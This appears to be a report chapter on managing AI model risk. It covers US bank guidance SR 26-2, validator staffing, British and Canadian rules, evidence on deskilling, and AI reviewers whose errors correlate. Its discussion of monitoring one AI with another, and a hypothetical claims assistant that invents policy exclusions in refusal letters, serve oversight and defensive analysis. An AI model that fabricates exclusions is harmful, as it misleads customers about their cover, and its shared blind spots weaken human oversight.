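On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new text appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge, but is much shorter and less specific:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
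|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those the agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods, including some based on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
| Independence | Generally no role in building or using the model and no stake in the result | Enough to stay objective |
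| Power to restrict models | Risk-control staff should have it | Reviewers need enough standing to bring about changes |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |
| Departing from the guidance | Banks should confirm that their practices conform | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |

The 2026 guidance relies more on materiality, which combines a model's exposure with its purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model. A model for $5 billion of mortgages matters more than an identical one for $20 million of loans to staff. A model with low exposure can still be important because of its purpose, for example if the bank uses it to meet a legal requirement. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more important.

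Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which comes from complexity, uncertain assumptions and poor data. JPMorgan's VaR model and Silicon Valley Bank's deposit model would both have been material under SR 26-2, so neither would have received the lighter treatment.

### For and against the flexibility

Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review", not on how a bank organizes its risk management. This suits banks with few specialists. A bank with five quantitative analysts can't easily put three of them in a separate department, but it can hire outside validators or have analysts review models they didn't build. In ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, the specialist Oden argues that using outside validators is defensible if they have the expertise and authority to challenge the people who own and build the models.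 The consulting firm Ankura, in *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, likewise suggests outside help or a clearer separation of duties for banks with limited staff.

JPMorgan's losses support this view to some extent, because its model review group was separate from the CIO and the review was still poor. An examiner who checked the organization chart but didn't ask for a comparison of the two models would have been reassured.

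The shift KPMG describes away from "rigid organizational design" is also smaller than it looks, because the agencies had already written in 2011 that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". Many banks may have built separate departments because these were the easiest evidence of independence to show an examiner.

That is also the best argument for keeping some structural rules. An examiner can find out in an afternoon whom a validator reports to and who sets her bonus, but judging whether she reviewed a credit model rigorously takes another expert several days. MathWorks, which sells modelling software, points out that examiners and auditors used to have a relatively detailed set of activities to check. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

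A bigger concern is that the change could weaken validators' influence inside the bank. A validator facing an impatient head of lending could once argue that examiners would object to an unvalidated model. Under the new guidance, examiners won't criticize a bank solely for using one. The agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. But a bank's practices may not look unsafe until conditions change, as they did for Silicon Valley Bank.

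SR 26-2 partly restates a general policy the agencies adopted in 2021, that guidance isn't binding. Still, the statement is easier to quote in an argument with a validator when it appears in the guidance itself. Letting banks choose their own structure seems reasonable if they have to show results, such as models they restricted after a review. Dropping both the yearly review and the threat of criticism makes it easier for a bank to have neither the structure nor the results.

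### How many validators a bank needs

Validators are scarce, and banks seldom publish how many they employ. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2017 that the number of models at large banks was growing by 10% to 25% a year. If the number of validators grows more slowly, each has more models to review, and reviews may become shorter or later.

An invented bank with 600 models shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose each validator has 1,500 hours a year for reviews, and each model that doesn't get a full validation in a given year gets a ten-hour check, as SR 11-7's yearly review might have required:

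| Materiality | Models | Full validation | Hours each | Full validation hours a year | Yearly check hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | Every 2 years | 400 | 12,000 | 300 |
| Medium | 180 | Every 3 years | 200 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| Low | 360 | Every 5 years | 80 | 5,760 | 2,880 |

The total is 34,140 hours, so the bank needs 23 validators, or one for every 26 models. If it has only 20, it falls behind by 4,140 hours a year, the equivalent of ten full validations of its most important models.

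Under SR 26-2, the bank could replace all the work on low-materiality models with two hours of monitoring each. That would save 7,920 hours, and the bank would need just under 18 validators, so its staff of twenty would have time to spare. But if one in twenty of the low ratings is wrong, 18 models that deserve a proper validation will never get one. The owners have good reasons to prefer a low rating, as the federal agencies had with their AI inventories, so the bank should spend some of the spare time checking a random sample of the 360 low-rated models.

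Models per validator is a poor measure for comparing banks because one bank may count every version of a credit score as a separate model, while another counts them all as one. A better measure is the number of high-materiality models that are overdue for validation but still in use without restrictions. Validation backlogs would not have explained the failures at JPMorgan or Silicon Valley Bank, since JPMorgan reviewed its model and Silicon Valley Bank commissioned a study of its deposits.

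The share of AI uses that need a full review may be fairly small. Firms surveyed by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024) rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16% as high. These are the firms' own ratings, so the share that needs a full review could be larger.

### Reviewing generative AI

Banks have to decide for themselves how to review generative AI. The agencies excluded it and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", and said that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as those used for credit scores.

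For tools that write text, the exclusion changed less than it appears to. SR 11-7 covered methods with quantitative output, such as a probability or a price, so a chatbot that drafts letters did not fit its definition of a model well. A footnote also called for rigorous controls on more qualitative approaches but did not describe those controls. Banks that validated their chatbots under SR 11-7 anyway were applying its principles more widely than its wording required.

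*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about AI agents on their own. ProSight reports that Oden advises considering a separate plan for generative AI. MathWorks, which sells modelling software and so benefits from more validation, warns that it would be risky for a bank to stop validating such systems because the guidance no longer covers them. In April the agencies planned to ask banks how they use generative and agentic AI, and the OCC has since given its examiners the November framework.

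Most banks and insurers buy the underlying model from a supplier, which makes it hard to examine how the model works. In the 2024 British survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. SR 11-7 advised banks that can't look inside a supplier's model to test how its output responds to small changes in the input, compare the model with others, and rely on their own results instead of the supplier's.

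The insurer could apply all of this to its claims assistant:

- For conceptual soundness, reviewers would check which policy documents the assistant retrieves and what happens when it finds none.
- To test its sensitivity, they would submit the same claim in ten different wordings and count how often the decision changes.
- Benchmarking would mean giving 500 old claims to a second AI system and having an experienced handler settle every disagreement.
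- Outcomes analysis would compare the assistant's decisions with the results of appeals and complaints.

Two AI systems may share the same weakness, so agreement between them provides limited reassurance. The agencies made this point about conventional models in 2011, warning that a good match with a benchmark could give a bank a "false degree of comfort".

The analysis of overrides is perhaps the most useful part of SR 11-7 for an organization with thousands of lightly trained users. A user overrides a model by ignoring, changing or reversing its output. Banks should record the reason for each override and check whether the user was right. If users override a model often, or their overrides consistently improve results, the model probably needs repair.

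At the insurer, every edit to a drafted letter is an override. The company can compare the assistant's drafts with the letters that handlers actually send, so it can detect a fault even if the handler who corrected it didn't report it. Suppose handlers normally delete a paragraph from 2% of refusal letters, and in one week the rate for travel insurance rises to 9%. An expert who reads twenty of those letters will probably see whether the assistant has started inventing exclusions. Most edits will only change the tone, so the company needs software to pick out changes of substance. The comparison will also miss errors that every handler accepted, and handlers will dislike it if their manager uses it to judge them.

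### British and Canadian rules

Britain and Canada define "model" more broadly than the United States does. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* since May 2024. They cover banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A model's output can be qualitative, so a system that produces text can count as a model. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for managing its model risk, and independent validation is one of the five principles.

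Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The new version explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and it covers federally regulated insurers, whereas the 2017 version still in force applies to deposit-taking institutions such as banks. A Canadian company like the insurer will therefore have to list its models, rate their risks and match the depth of review to the rating.

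An international bank may have to apply the British or Canadian standard to a chatbot that SR 26-2 excludes. It could run a separate system for each country, but using the broader definition everywhere would probably be simpler and would avoid arguments about whether a tool counts as generative AI.

### What other organizations can copy

Even without a bank examiner, any large organization can keep an inventory of its AI systems, name an owner for each and have someone independent test the important ones. The insurer may already employ some of the people it needs, because actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, often review each other's pricing models. They know statistics and policies but may know little about language models, so the company could pair an actuary with an outside specialist. SR 11-7 sensibly adds that someone inside the organization must understand the specialist's work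 well enough to evaluate it.

The power to restrict a system is harder to copy because a senior manager has to give it up. The insurer could write it into the approval of every high-risk AI use. Each finding would have an owner and a deadline, and if the owner missed the deadline, the system would automatically switch to a safer mode, such as drafting without sending. Only a named executive outside the claims department could extend the deadline, and only by giving the board a written reason. If JPMorgan had attached such a condition to its approval, the CIO would have had to automate its spreadsheets or go back to the old model.

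Bank examiners can read a bank's files without management's permission, compare it with other banks and force it to act. An organization can't create this kind of oversight for itself. The possibility of a visit from examiners gives validators influence even when no visit happens. A hospital group or retailer usually has no equivalent for most of its AI systems. Internal auditors who report directly to the board are the closest substitute, but the company still pays them and decides how many to employ.

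Examiners are no guarantee either, since they missed or reacted slowly to the warning signs at both banks. An organization without examiners should therefore make the results of independent reviews available to its staff. A claims handler who knows that the reviewers limited the assistant to claims under $5,000 can object when a manager asks her to use it for a $20,000 claim.

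## Deskilling and the supply of future experts

Claims handlers, central experts and independent reviewers can judge AI output only if they can do at least part of the work themselves. Most of the insurer's current staff learned that work before the company had an AI assistant. If AI takes over the tasks they learned from, handlers may catch fewer faults each year, and the company may struggle to replace its experts when they leave.

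### Losing a skill, never learning it, and trying less hard

Deskilling, in the strict sense, is the loss of an ability that a person once had. A handler who has worked with travel policies for twenty years knows which exclusions they contain. After several years of approving the assistant's drafts, she may no longer remember them well enough to notice an invented one. An engineer who has stopped tracing faults by hand may likewise have to ask an AI tool whether a handler's flag is right, and be unable to check the answer.

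Office workers have lost skills to automation before. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

A handler who has never decided a claim without an AI draft, such as one who joined last year, may never have learned how. He will miss faults from his first day, and a refresher course can't restore knowledge he never had. The damage takes longer to appear among experts because the current ones still know their work. The company notices the gap only when it looks for their successors.

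People can also keep a skill but stop using it. A handler may know where to find the exclusions but not open the policy, because the assistant is nearly always right. An expert with a long queue may read the AI's summary of a flag and skip the claim file. This overlaps with automation bias, but people who expect help may also look less carefully when the AI is switched off.

Reduced effort, lost skill and skill never learned all lower the detection rate, so the company can't tell from the rate alone which problem it has. To find out, it could take the assistant away from a group of handlers for a month and tell them that someone will check their work. Handlers who had only been trying less hard should improve within days. Those who had lost a skill would need weeks of practice, and those who never had it would need proper training.

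Some lost skills don't matter. In a letter about a Polish colonoscopy study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", because doctors who practise one part of a task less can give more attention to the others. They consider this unsafe only if an organization fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. The insurer can let its handlers forget how to lay out a letter, but they still need to know how to interpret a policy exclusion.

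### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed, so a drop in this share could mean that the doctor is missing more of them or that patients have fewer.

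Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

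In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of AI. They analysed 5,013 examinations and found no significant difference between the periods before and after.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
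| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Use of AI during the later period | On other days | None |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate |
| Experienced doctors | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | Not studied | 31.9% to 36.3% |

The difference in timing may explain much of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become used to waiting for its markings. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might fade once the AI is gone, which would be better explained by reduced effort than by a lost skill.

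The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian study left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are easy to overlook. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same before and after, so the doctors may mainly have missed small growths that the Norwegian study would not have counted.

The Norwegian study also could not rule out a moderate loss. Pedersen and colleagues put its power (the chance of detecting a five-point change) at 87%, but that figure applies to a comparison of all 13 doctors. A rough calculation gives about 70% for the experienced doctors alone and just over 40% for the inexperienced ones, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three. A true fall of three or four points would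 therefore fit both studies.

The inexperienced doctors also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden some deskilling. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

The Polish result also has weaknesses. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to treat people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop in detection.

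Even with AI switched on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. This makes a simple deskilling explanation harder to accept. Either the doctors had become less careful both with and without AI, or something else had changed at the centres.

Together, the studies are weak evidence that experienced people who use AI for some of their work do worse on the work they do without it. They offer no good evidence of a lasting loss. The insurer should expect some drop in performance when its assistant fails, but it has little reason to think that a few months of use will permanently damage an experienced handler's judgement.

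### Experiments on effort and learning

Randomized experiments outside medicine give firmer evidence that using AI causes people to do worse once they no longer have it, though most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants could ask GPT-5, which had the solutions, for help with a series of problems. They then lost access without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone.

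| Problems | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

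The people with AI had practised less, rather than forgotten fractions during ten minutes with a chatbot, and some of them also gave up sooner. Skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The participants also knew that wrong answers had no consequences for them, whereas a handler's mistakes can cost a customer money.

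In the second experiment, most people who had AI used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked it for hints or explanations later solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Because people chose how to use the AI, those who asked for hints or explanations may have been more motivated to begin with, although the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test.

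Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they could not measure how long the effect lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such experiments, describes one by Barcaui with a delayed test. Of 120 students, those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

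Programmers who use AI to work with unfamiliar software also learn less about it, and they miss knowledge that matters for oversight. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a later quiz without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

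The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The problem isn't limited to beginners, since more than half of the participants had at least seven years of experience and people at every level did worse with AI. The insurer's central experts have to learn a new system whenever a supplier replaces the model, and they could easily finish that work without understanding the system they are supposed to judge.

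In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found that finished work can hide this lack of understanding. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a simple web game with either an AI agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Students with the agent built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code. In the chatbot group, students who knew more about web programming built better games, but in the agent group, stronger and weaker students built about equally good ones.

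If the insurer promotes local leads based on their output, it may therefore choose people who can't explain that output. Interviewing them about a few of their past decisions, without letting them use AI, would be a better test.

Juniors may also be losing some informal teaching. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they less often talked problems through with peers or stepped through code to find a fault, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. These are self-reports, and the developers also reported fixing about as many bugs as before.

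### When AI helped people learn

Some people who trained with AI have later done better without it than people who trained without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though many of the times were missing. Frequent alerts during training may have taught them to inspect it thoroughly.

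This result is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients would normally make it, because the comparison is between two groups of three doctors. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors' results before AI ranged from 22% to 46%. With that much variation, two groups of three could easily differ by five points by chance. Orzeszko and colleagues also used existing records and did not assign the doctors to their training.

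Fan describes larger randomized experiments in which the effect of AI help depended on its form. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students different kinds of access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice results by 127%, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam.

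In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised the later unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

The colonoscopy software gives more of a hint than an answer, since it marks a spot and leaves the doctor to decide what it is. The insurer's assistant gives a finished decision with reasons, much like the chatbot that hurt the students' exam results. The insurer's new handlers are therefore at greater risk than the AI-trained doctors were, even if the encouraging result from those six doctors is real.

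### Fewer juniors, fewer experts

A company that hires fewer beginners can run short of experts even if AI doesn't make anyone less skilled. Suppose a large company has 100 experts and 400 juniors. Each year 8% of the experts leave and 2% of the juniors qualify to replace them. That is eight people each way, so the number of experts stays at 100.

If AI does much of the juniors' work and the company cuts their number to 200, only four qualify each year. After t years, the number of experts is

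50 + 50 × 0.92^t

| Years after the cut | Experts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 20 | 59 |
| Long run | 50 |

The decline stops at 50 experts because 8% of 50 is four, so as many leave as qualify. The decline would be the same if the company kept all 400 juniors but only half as many learned enough to qualify. Halving the number of experts who leave would keep the total at 100, so better pay for experts might be cheaper than it looks.

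A smaller team also has longer queues. If the original 100 experts were busy 80% of the time, then by the seventh year the remaining ones would have more work than they could do. Better tools might help, since 72 experts who each handled 40% more work could do the work of the original 100. But the experts would also have more AI to oversee.

In the formula, the decline starts sooner than it would in practice. If a new recruit needs at least five years to qualify, cutting recruitment saves money at once but doesn't reduce the number of experts for five years. By then the managers who made the cut may have moved on. Recovery is also slow. If the company went back to 400 juniors after ten years, and the usual 2% of them qualified each year, it would still have only 88 experts ten years later.

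If each of the insurer's twelve central experts has an 8% chance of leaving in a given year, the company will lose about one a year on average, but there is about a one in four chance that two or more will leave in the same year. The company therefore has to start training successors before anyone leaves.

### Is AI reducing junior hiring?

Some firms that have adopted AI already seem to be hiring fewer juniors, according to early studies by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which Fan cites. Other economists, including Luis Garicano, have modelled what could happen if automation removes the entry-level tasks through which juniors pick up unwritten knowledge.

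It is harder to establish that AI caused the declines. AI can now do much of the drafting and basic coding that firms used to give to beginners, so the explanation is plausible. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. Those companies were also among the first to adopt AI. A firm under pressure to cut costs might both freeze hiring and buy AI tools.

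A larger fall among juniors than among senior staff at the same firm would suggest that AI was the cause, but wouldn't prove it, because hiring freezes in any downturn affect beginners most, since they don't yet have jobs. Stronger evidence would be a fall that was concentrated in the tasks AI does best and continued after the firm's other hiring had recovered.

How long the shortage lasts depends on its cause. Beginners' jobs may come back when borrowing gets cheaper, but not if AI has replaced the work. In either case, a company should count its juniors and the number who qualify each year before deciding that it needs fewer juniors.

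### What might preserve skills

Nobody has yet proved that a remedy for deskilling works in an ordinary workplace. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish and Norwegian studies, says there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The evidence is indirect, and some remedies have more of it than others.

Changing when people see the AI's answer has the best support, because the experiment with high-school students tested something close to it. The insurer could hide the assistant's draft from new handlers until they had recorded their own decision and the policy clause they relied on. This would slow them down, so the insurer might require it for every claim in a handler's first year and for a random tenth of claims after that. Nobody has tested this on claims staff, and a chatbot that gives students hints is different from a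 screen that withholds a draft. The insurer should therefore start with half of its new recruits and compare the two groups' unaided decisions after a year.

Regular unaided work is the most common proposal. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate checks of performance with and without it. But the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than they had before. If the drop was real, alternating between AI days and unaided days did not prevent it. Longer periods without AI might work better, as in Norway, or people may need feedback on what they missed.

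Unaided work need not reduce output much. If a handler is half as productive without the assistant, one unaided day in twenty cuts output by 2.5%. For 500 handlers, that is like losing twelve or thirteen of them. This loss is small enough for the insurer to try unaided days in one department before deciding about the rest.

Tests with planted errors measure skill better than they preserve it. Airline pilots have to pass simulator tests every six months. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, the physician Robert Wachter suggests that medicine could learn from this. He also proposes AI tools that occasionally test or coach their users.

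A test of the whole department can be fairly small. The insurer would need about 1,065 planted errors in each period, or just over two per handler, to have an 80% chance of noticing that the handlers' detection rate had fallen from 60% to 54%. Two errors are too few to judge an individual, so the insurer shouldn't use them to rank people. It should also run the test with and without the assistant, because a handler who has lost skill may still do well when the assistant is right.

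Planted errors might also make people try harder, since people miss fewer faults when faults are more common. To raise the share of faulty letters from 1% to 10%, the insurer would have to plant more than one faulty letter a day among each handler's 15. That would be a lot of extra work for an uncertain gain, but it may be worthwhile for claims where a mistake could do serious harm.

Rotation through the expert team has the least direct evidence, and no trial shows that it works. The case for it rests partly on Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers seemed to learn from errors they had to fix themselves. The central experts see far more faults than any one handler, so six months with them should give a junior much more of that practice. But a junior who spends those months forwarding AI-written diagnoses would probably learn little, and the experts would need time to teach.

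It is also the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the supply of experts. A company that has cut its juniors from 400 to 200 needs 4% of them to qualify each year, instead of 2%, to keep 100 experts. If it can't reach that rate, it will have to hire experts from other companies, which may have cut junior jobs too.

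## AI reviewers between users and experts

A company that is short of experts can give some of the experts' work to AI. At the insurer, an AI system could screen the assistant's drafts before a handler sees them and hold back the doubtful ones. It could also mark the sentence in a refusal letter that the handler should compare with the policy. Or it could answer questions that would otherwise go to an expert, such as whether an exclusion applies to a cancelled ferry.

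Mistakes have different consequences in each role. If the screener passes a bad draft, the handler can still catch it, but may read less carefully because the screener has already caught most of the other faults. A bad adviser draws the handler's attention to the wrong sentence. A wrong answer is the most serious mistake, because the handler acts on it and no expert hears about the question.

*Co-audit* (2023), an early account of tools for the advising role, argues that people need this help because AI makes different mistakes from humans. AI errors have no motive behind them, so readers can't guess the reason for one as they often can with a colleague's mistake.

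### AI in the knowledge hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (*Journal of Political Economy*, December 2025), adds AI to Garicano's hierarchy. In the model, each person has a fixed amount of knowledge, and experts called "solvers" help workers. AI turns computing power into any number of agents with identical knowledge. Autonomous AI can be a worker or a solver, while AI that isn't autonomous can only advise human workers.

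The effect of autonomous AI depends on whose knowledge it matches. "Basic" AI, which matches a worker's knowledge, takes over routine work, and the best solvers switch to helping AI agents. The most capable workers become solvers, so the remaining workers get help from less knowledgeable people than before. "Advanced" AI, which matches a solver's knowledge, pushes the least knowledgeable solvers into routine work.

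Ide and Talamàs illustrate this with a population whose knowledge is evenly spread and a solver who spends half a unit of time on each question. The AI can solve 42.5% of problems (basic) or 85% (advanced). Solving their equations for these values gives the following pay, where 1 is the value of one solved problem:

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
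| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI, adviser only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, adviser only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI gives the most knowledgeable people cheap workers to supervise. Adviser-only AI helps the least knowledgeable most, because it answers their questions and doesn't compete for their work. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, since restricting AI to advice leaves computing power idle. People who know exactly as much as an autonomous AI always lose income. In this example, their pay falls from 0.58 to 0.43 with basic AI, and from 1.00 to 0.85 with advanced AI.

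Some people are better off skipping the AI adviser. When the model includes advanced adviser-only AI, people who can solve more than about 73% of problems alone still ask a human, because a question can be escalated only once and the AI can seldom solve the problems they can't. The insurer's best handlers should likewise be able to go straight to an expert.

All these results depend on the same optimistic assumption as Garicano's original model, that wrong answers never look plausible. In these models, an AI that solves 85% of problems fails visibly on the other 15%.

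A firm in the model also never uses AI to help other AI, because both would know the same things. The model therefore offers no support for having one AI review another. The argument for such review depends on whether the second AI would notice the first one's mistakes.

### The argument for a small expert team

The argument that AI reviewers make large expert teams unnecessary has four premises:

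1. The reviewer catches faults that users miss.
2. Its errors are independent of the errors of the AI it checks.
3. Somebody can verify that the reviewer works.
4. The company can still hold somebody responsible for the results.

If all four hold, the argument is strong. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults and the insurer's handlers then miss 40% of those. Only 4% of faults would reach customers, and the experts could spend most of their time on repairs.

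### Does AI catch what people miss?

The first premise has good support from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the others from AI. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About 26% of the issues that the AI reviewers found were ones no human reviewer had raised.

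The comparison probably makes the AI reviewers look somewhat better than they are. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, and people who list everything they notice will include more minor points. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't share, such as losing track of material spread over several files. They consider AI reviewers "complements to, not substitutes for" human ones. The AI models in the study are now several versions old, so some of these weaknesses may have lessened.

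People who work with AI reviewers tend to agree that AI reviews complement human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed participants in a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% also agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These figures record opinions, so they don't show how often either kind of reviewer actually missed something.

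A randomized trial from June 2026 tested AI as an adviser to 72 physicians. All of them had completed AI training and saw diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. One group also got a cue about accuracy and a warning signal averaged from three other AI models. That group did 7.6 percentage points better than those who saw only the advice.

This is encouraging, because the general warnings in the consultants' experiment had shown no such benefit. The gain is about half the size of the 14-point gap that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial with 44 physicians, although the two designs are too different for a close comparison. Because the two cues were presented together, the other models may account for only part of the gain. An average gain can also hide losses in cases where the signal makes doctors doubt sound advice or trust a mistake that all the models share.

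### Shared errors

Research on AI models used as judges provides the best test of the second premise. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better in 400 comparisons with known answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). When one judge was wrong, a given other judge was also wrong in 64% of cases, 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent.

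If two models each have an error rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 8.3% and ρ = 0.56, this gives 60%, close to the measured 64%. If the errors were independent, ρ would be zero and the chance would be 8.3%.

The insurer's AI makes 1,000 wrong claim decisions a month. A second AI would miss 83 of them if its errors were independent of the first AI's, but 640 if the two shared errors as often as these judges did. If handlers caught 60% of the wrong decisions that reached them, 256 would remain with shared errors, compared with 33 with independent errors and 400 with no AI reviewer. The reviewer would still help, but far less than one would expect from its 92% accuracy.

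The reviewer could also raise more false alarms than the experts can check. If it were wrong about 8.3% of the 99,000 sound decisions too, it would raise about 8,200 false flags a month, while the twelve experts can check only 5,400 flags in total.

Choosing a reviewer from a different supplier may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for models from the same company. Errors overlapped much less between leading models and small open-weight ones, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong far more often. The table expresses each panel's shared errors as an equivalent number of independent judges:

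| Panel | Average accuracy per judge | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
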